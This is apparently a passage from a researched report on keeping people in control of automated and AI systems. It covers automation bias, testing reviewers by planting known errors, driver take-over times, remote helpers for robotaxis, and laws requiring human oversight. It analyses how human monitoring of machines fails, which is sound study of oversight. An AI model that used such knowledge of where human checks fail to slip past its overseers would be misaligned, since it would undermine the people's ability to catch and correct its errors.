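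This result is compatible with the others because the studies differ in their baselines, error rates and tasks.

| Study | What the researchers compared people using AI with | How often the AI was wrong | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | The AI, and people's own first answers | 10% to 100% | Classify a heart sound |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The same people when the suggestion was right | 30% after the first ten cases | Choose a category for a mammogram |
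| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | The better of people alone and AI alone | Varied | Mostly choosing between set options |
| Gommers and colleagues | Two radiologists without AI | The rate of a real product in routine use | Find cancers among mostly healthy women |

Whether AI suggestions improve a reviewer's accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time after a right suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. This example assumes they would have been right 70% of the time unaided, which nobody measured. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, their accuracy with the AI is 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8 = 62%, so the AI does harm. If 5% are wrong, their accuracy is 77%, so the AI helps. The AI stops helping when about 16% of its suggestions are wrong. At the 5% rate, the radiologists would still be right 76%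 of the time even if they caught none of the AI's errors.

An AI can therefore improve results while the people using it miss most of its errors. The Swedish trial compared two ways of running a screening service and had no group in which the AI worked alone. It is good evidence for the service as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists would catch a malfunction.

In the trial, people and AI also divided the work, with the AI deciding which mammograms needed a second reader. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task tended to have better results. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

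### Planting errors in a working system

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch in everyday work by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to their normal queue, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A laboratory result doesn't give that rate for a particular team.

The number of planted errors depends on the precision needed. For a 95% confidence interval, it is roughly

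*n* = *h* × (1 − *h*) × (1.96 ÷ *d*)²

where *h* is the catch rate and *d* is the margin of error. Because nobody knows *h* in advance, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 0.25 × 384 = 96.

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed | Cases needed to collect as many natural errors, if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 43 | About 2,150 |
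| 10 points | 96 | About 4,800 |
| 5 points | 384 | About 19,200 |

Waiting for natural errors takes even more work than the last column shows, because someone would have to recheck every case to find the wrong ones. If 2% of cases contain planted errors, a reviewer who handles 96 cases a day sees about two planted errors a day and 96 in ten weeks. If eight reviewers share 96 planted errors, the result applies only to the team as a whole, because 12 errors each are too few to judge individuals.

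A test can follow these steps:

1. Collect errors that the system has really made, with the right answers. Invented errors are often too obvious.
2. Include every important kind, such as false alarms, missed problems and plausible wrong details.
3. Add some outputs that experts have confirmed to be correct, to measure how often reviewers overturn good work.
4. Tell reviewers that some cases are tests, but not which ones.
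5. Intercept each planted error after the reviewer responds, so that a missed one never takes effect.
6. Show the reviewer the right answer straight away.
7. Report the catch rate for each kind of error, with its margin.

Airports have the longest experience with this method. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether they found it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

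Buser and colleagues asked how many images it takes to separate good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. Lengthening a test by a factor *k* changes its reliability from *r* to *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 200 images would give 1.4 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

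The images measured screeners' performance less reliably as the screeners improved. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last half-year 189 were needed because most screeners were finding nearly all of them. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate planted images. Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic, so they compared screeners' scores on planted images with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests, but scores on the planted images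 were higher overall. A catch rate from planted errors is better for comparing teams or months than for estimating how many real errors get through.

### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations count how often reviewers overturn the machine, because the figure is already in their records. But very different reviewers can have the same override rate. Suppose the machine produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who overturns exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, and so does a reviewer who overturns 20 correct outputs and misses every error.

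| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overturned | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 2% | 50% |
| Carla | 0 | 20 | 2% | 0% |

A rising override rate doesn't prove that review is working either. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, participants rejected at most 29% of the AI's recommendations in the first block and 58% in the last. By then, their accuracy had fallen by 23 points and was lower than that of unaided people.

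A hospital could still have used the same records to detect that the AI was failing. Few participants noticed the decline, but their pooled answers would have shown disagreement with the AI at least doubling within 40 cases. Sánchez suggests tracking disagreement between doctors and AI as a warning sign, but notes that researchers have yet to test whether this works in practice.

Individual reviewers can't detect some failures. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't calculate such rates. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share the job of detecting malfunctions.

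### What raises the catch rate

Planting errors can improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens of letters for a rare target and added extra screens that always contained one, with feedback after each answer. In one experiment, the share of real targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms remained rare. In another, students searched for two kinds of target but the extra screens contained only one kind, and students got no better at finding the other.

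Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra screens work by making targets seem more common. A short test with many planted errors will therefore overstate the normal catch rate, and the benefit will probably fade when the planting stops. Planting a few errors permanently is better, though the benefit at work may be smaller than in the experiment, where a quarter of the screens were planted.

Feedback may also help people learn when to trust a machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review and found that only ten included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the right answers. When the AI explained its suggestions and people got feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard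 deviations, though the true effect could be zero. When people got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better one alone by 0.31 standard deviations. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

Other remedies have mixed or disappointing results:

- Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review. Dratsch nevertheless suggests showing confidence, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable.
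- Warning people did not stop clinicians from following wrong advice on chest X-rays, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, even when they knew the system was unreliable.
- Training in the use of AI did not fully protect 44 doctors in a trial that Sánchez describes. After a 20-hour course, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.
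- Making people search for longer has mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list earlier experiments in which neither a forced delay before answering nor live feedback on unexamined parts of the screen solved the problem of rare targets. Experiments with a second searcher disagree.

Evidence is also mixed on whether reviewers should form a view before seeing the AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, while Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. An organisation should therefore test the order on its own cases before requiring it of all reviewers.

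Asking reviewers for a first answer on a sample of cases is useful even if it doesn't raise the catch rate, because it measures how well they do unaided. That baseline can change. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations). In procedures without AI, they found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain the fall. But if reviewers do lose skill, "no worse than the unaided person" becomes easier to meet each year, so an organisation should also compare new results with the baseline it measured before it introduced AI.

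## Deciding when a person must stay in the control path

A reviewer who catches most errors may still be in the wrong place. If a car has to brake within a second, no one can review the decision in time, and if a user can undo a mistake with one click, a reviewer mostly adds delay. An organisation can decide where a person belongs by asking five questions, in order, about each kind of action its system takes.

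1. Is there time for a person to notice a problem, understand it and act? If not, the machine has to respond by itself, within limits that people set in advance.
2. Can the person see the error? If not, their approval adds nothing, and the organisation should rely on limits and audits, or stop automating the decision.
3. Can anyone undo the action? If undoing it is cheap, nobody needs to check it beforehand. If it is possible only for a while, a person should have a veto window. If it is impossible and the harm would be serious, there should be a gate.
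4. Does the case need authority that only a person holds? If so, the process should wait at a gate for someone who has it.
5. Does the law require a person? If so, the organisation needs whatever arrangement the law specifies, even if the earlier answers point to something else.

| Answers | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No time to act | Limits set in advance | Emergency braking |
| Time, but no way to see the error | Limits set in advance, and audits of many cases | A risk score that draws on thousands of records |
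| Time and a visible error, cheap to undo | No person beforehand | Sorting email into folders |
| Time and a visible error, possible to undo for a while | Veto window | A bank transfer that leaves after a day |
| Time and a visible error, impossible to undo | Gate | Deleting the only copy of a file |
| A person's authority or the law is necessary | Usually a gate | Refusing to pay for medical treatment |

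The answers can conflict. A law may require a person to approve decisions that arrive too fast to read, or whose errors nobody can see. Their approval would then satisfy an inspector without protecting anyone. In that case, the organisation should slow the process down, give the person better evidence, or not use the system for those decisions.

### How much time a person needs

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when an obstacle appears 45 metres ahead. The car would reach it in 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 seconds. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* proposes a system for cars that hand control back to a driver. The system first subtracts a safety margin from the distance, so with a margin of 10 metres the driver would have (45 − 10) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.2 seconds. It compares this with the time a driver needs to react, take hold of the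 controls and steady the car. If the driver needs longer, the system strengthens the warning and brakes or steers by itself.

Drivers usually need longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Take-over time was measured from the warning, or from when the hazard appeared, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds, in which the car would travel 82 metres.

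| Source | Condition | Take-over time | Distance at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Urgent situations, average | 2.25 seconds | 68 metres |
| Zhang and colleagues | All conditions, average | 2.72 seconds | 82 metres |
| Zhang and colleagues | Driver holding a device, average | 3.61 seconds | 108 metres |
| Department for Transport | Averages for different activities | 3.08 to 5.25 seconds | 92 to 158 metres |
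| UDV | Time by which 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation | 7 to 8 seconds | 210 to 240 metres |

The last two rows come from the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) and from UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, which reports a simulator experiment with 60 people.

Braking alone could not prevent the collision in this example. A car braking hard on a dry road slows by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56 metres to stop. If it brakes at once, it still hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second, but with a fifth of its original energy. The average driver in these studies would not have touched the controls by then. People can still contribute by deciding beforehand how fast the car may go, on which roads it may drive itself, and how readily it brakes.

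The measured take-over times depend partly on how much time drivers had. Within the same experiment, drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer on average, so a driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Drivers were also one second faster on their second take-over. People who meet one emergency in a year of uneventful driving won't have that advantage.

A driver may take over quickly but badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and links shorter take-over times to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because the most dangerous situations produce both quick responses and crashes. The review also associates urgent requests with slower take-overs, whereas the one by Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

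The British study shows that drivers may take the wheel before they are ready to drive. The Department for Transport wanted to know which activities are safe in a car whose lane-keeping system expects the driver to take over within 10 seconds. The researchers analysed data from 87 people who read magazines, drank water or used a phone while a simulated car drove itself. Participants had up to 30 seconds to respond and were not told about the 10-second limit. Most took over in well under 10 seconds, but the slowest took 24.4 seconds, after reading a magazine. At one of the two test sites, only 12% of those playing Tetris on a phone had fully put it away when they started to drive, compared with 83% at the other. Participants at both sites rarely checked their mirrors.

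A designer therefore has to plan for more than the average. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single take-over time suits every situation. They propose

time to allow = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to understand the scene and steady the car. In the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed that recommended how much time to allow, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer 6.00 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 260 metres in that combined time, so it has to detect the problem much earlier than its own brakes would require. Too much time is also a problem, because drivers may see no hazard and dismiss the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the time to the driver, using signs such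 as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free.

Some cars give the driver very little warning. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real vehicles asked the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane, so a driver who relied on that request would have had no chance to act.

The same comparison applies outside driving. If a bank holds suspicious payments for 30 minutes and the supervisor checks the queue once an hour, she sees only about half of them in time to stop them. The hold should be long enough for a slow reviewer on a busy day to find out what a payment was for and decide whether to stop it.

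### Bainbridge's ironies

Giving people more time doesn't help much if they have forgotten how to do the job, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

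Automation itself makes it hard for a person to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If the readings then swing about, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own last adjustment was wrong. They also lack a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. They must take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

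Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

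Her conclusion was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was out of the question. For failures, her advice depended on speed and cost:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
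- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond.
- If there is less time, operators need responses that they have practised often on a realistic simulator, with the machine doing whatever they can't do quickly enough.
- If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

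Later evidence mostly supports her. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the same problems in three fields that depend on complex technology. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review that borrows her title, still proposed research on the issues she raised. The Polish doctors' colonoscopy results may reflect fading skill, and the coding testers' approval fatigue is an example of fading attention. Drivers were one second faster on their second take-over, which suggests that even brief practice helps, though they were also more likely to be expecting it.

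Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. But airport screening avoids most of this problem by telling screeners straight away when a gun in the picture was a test.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all three to make people behave more uniformly, but these methods work only because people adapt them to circumstances. She had made a similar point about procedures, which can't cover every event. If an organisation keeps a reviewer for their judgement but requires them to follow a checklist exactly, a program could do the checking.

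### What the person can see

When a computer makes decisions faster than people can and considers more factors, a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge concluded that a person monitoring the computer can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She wrote that this monitor "has been given an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should prevail in a disagreement if the organisation installed the computer because that judgement wasn't good enough.

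A person can catch an error only if they have independent evidence, know what a correct result would look like, and have time to compare the two. A doctor who can examine the patient may catch a wrong diagnosis, but a clerk who sees only a score of 612 can't tell whether it should have been 680. The best way to check whether reviewers can catch errors is to plant some, as in the experiments on catch rates. If reviewers miss nearly all of them, requiring their approval only slows the process down.

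An organisation can sometimes make errors visible, but this can limit the system and add work for the people checking it. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer whose decisions people have to check must use methods they can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even when a faster method exists. A loan program, for example, might have to use ten factors that an officer can look up instead of a thousand that nobody can. She also described a study in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators made every decision themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

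### Driverless cars and the people who advise them

A gate is safe only where the process can wait. A loan application can wait overnight, but an aircraft in flight can't stop while someone decides. Driverless taxis are between the two, because a car that can't handle a situation can usually slow down, stop and request help.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, describes the arrangement in *Advice, not control* (2026). A car sends its helpers a question, for example about a blocked road, and they reply with advice that the car "can decide to use or reject". The helpers don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which would be far too few to drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team in the United States that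 handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

Response time explains this division of work. Waymo puts the typical delay at 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) would travel 4.5 metres during the round trip to an American helper, or 7.5 metres with a helper abroad. If the helper took two seconds to understand the picture and respond, the car would cover another 30 metres. Helpers are therefore too slow to help in an emergency, but the delay hardly matters when the car is standing still.

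The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects answers from seven American self-driving vehicle companies that the senator questioned in 2026. Their remote helpers generally advise and don't steer, but Tesla's staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies said their cars usually pull over if they can't reach a helper in time.

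When a self-driving car can't continue without an answer from its helper, the helper is in the control path for that one manoeuvre but not for the rest of the journey. All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had driven past a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it incorrect information. A car asks for help because it is uncertain, so it may be least able to reject a bad answer when it asks.

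Removing the helpers wouldn't solve the problem with school buses. Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 after cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the American road-safety regulator then opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents had happened after the fix.

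The senator's office is a critic of the industry, and some of its conclusions go beyond its evidence. For example, it treats overseas helpers as a safety risk because of their longer delays and foreign driving licences, but cites no comparison of their mistakes with those of American helpers. Its strongest complaint is that every company refused to disclose how often its cars request help. A regulator would need that figure to judge the arrangement, along with the share of helpers' answers that were wrong and the share of those wrong answers that the cars rejected.

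### Authority and what the law requires

Some acts are valid only if a particular person performs them. A program can draft a prison sentence or a prescription, but a judge must impose the sentence and someone licensed must issue the prescription. That person also has to be free to refuse. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that organisations' systems penalise the people whose job is to override the machine. An employer can check for this by comparing the pay and targets of staff who often override the machine with those of staff who rarely do.

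Laws differ in whether they require such a person, and where.

| Rule | Key words | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | People able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | A person in significant decisions, or one available afterwards |
| Arizona HB 2175 | "independent medical judgment" | A gate before certain denials of care |
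| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No fixed position |
| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" | A person's act in carrying out nuclear decisions, as a matter of policy |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override results and stop the system. These requirements mostly describe a person on the loop. The main exception is identifying people from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border control.

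The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, so McClune goes too far in objecting that nobody explains how to meet this requirement, but the article sets no minimum rate at which they must catch errors. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

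Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their own view and contest the result. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a person in the loop, which differs from the oversight required by Article 14.

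In 2023 the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. On that argument, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the agency had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. A score therefore still falls under Article 22 when a clerk makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

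Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Insurers may still approve treatment automatically, which is reasonable because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money. But the law can't ensure that the doctor spends long enough on each file, so a regulator should compare the number of refusals each doctor signs with the hours they worked.

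The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts from this review certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, where a person might not have time to approve each target.

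In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the department should stop using the phrase because it sets no minimum standard for what the person does and draws attention away from earlier choices, such as what to develop and how to use it. He would instead require "meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets, established by different means at different stages. This fits the time question better than a rule about the last step, because people can set limits in advance when a battle will move too fast for approvals. Without a test of what counts as meaningful, though, the new phrase will be as vague as the old one.

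American policy comes closest to requiring a person at the last step in its rules on nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the ..." on using them. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. The word "informing" matters because a president might give the order personally after seeing only what a program had selected, and a rule on the order alone would not cover this.

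### Whether a person is owed a human decision

Some people would keep a person in the control path even where the machine makes fewer mistakes, partly because somebody has to answer for the result. DiNapoli quotes the British air marshal Brian Burridge on the expectation that in war "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment". A person who made the decision can explain it, lose a job over it or stand trial for it, and knowing this may make them more careful.

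The other reason is that someone who loses a benefit or goes to prison can reasonably want to put their case to a person who can understand it and reconsider. They may have a fact that no form asks for, such as a sister's illness that explains six missed appointments. On this view, an accurate decision can still wrong someone if nobody listened to them. Public opinion is a more practical consideration. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without them.

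*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) disputes the assumption that people can provide the oversight these arguments depend on. It surveys 40 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the required oversight. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that companies can similarly set up a human review department to avoid the GDPR's protections, leaving the burden on reviewers with little power.

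A fatal crash in March 2018 is a well-known example of the worry about blame. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking down at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not recognised her as a pedestrian. It blamed the driver's inattention and also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

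An attentive driver would probably have braked, since 5.6 seconds is twice the average take-over time. But Uber had given its driver the job of watching a machine that rarely required her to intervene, work that Bainbridge thought nobody could do well for long. Punishing only the driver gives a company little reason to redesign the job.

Defenders of human decisions can reply that Green's evidence is about people who check an algorithm's output, often in a hurry. It doesn't follow that a judge or doctor who hears the whole case adds nothing, and adding a person does improve results on tasks where people outperform the machine. Defenders can also argue that the value of a hearing doesn't depend only on accuracy. Green's side can fairly answer that an official who signs whatever the program recommends gives the applicant no hearing and is accountable only in name. Neither argument supports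 a merely nominal reviewer, so the disagreement is about whether to improve the reviewer or look for protection elsewhere.

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic process had approved it. This would address failures that no individual reviewer can see, such as those of the sepsis warning system. It would also place responsibility on the people who chose the system and had the power to reject it.

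Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. An agency that wants an algorithm has a reason to present favourable evidence, and few members of the public have the time or knowledge to challenge it. An approval can go out of date when the supplier updates the software. Most importantly, a committee that approves a system in advance can't consider facts that emerge later in a particular case, such as a sister's illness. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, but doubts that it will keep accountability intact.

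The two approaches can be combined if each does what the other can't. An institution can decide whether to use the system, test its reviewers with planted errors and publish how many they catch. Individual officials can then concentrate on refusals and appeals, with enough time per case to hear the applicant and the power to overrule the machine. For the most serious decisions, a right to appeal isn't enough, because many people never appeal and someone wrongly imprisoned can't get the time back. In those cases an official should hear the person before the decision takes effect. The decision letter should name both the official who decided and the office that approved the system, so that the person knows where to complain about each.
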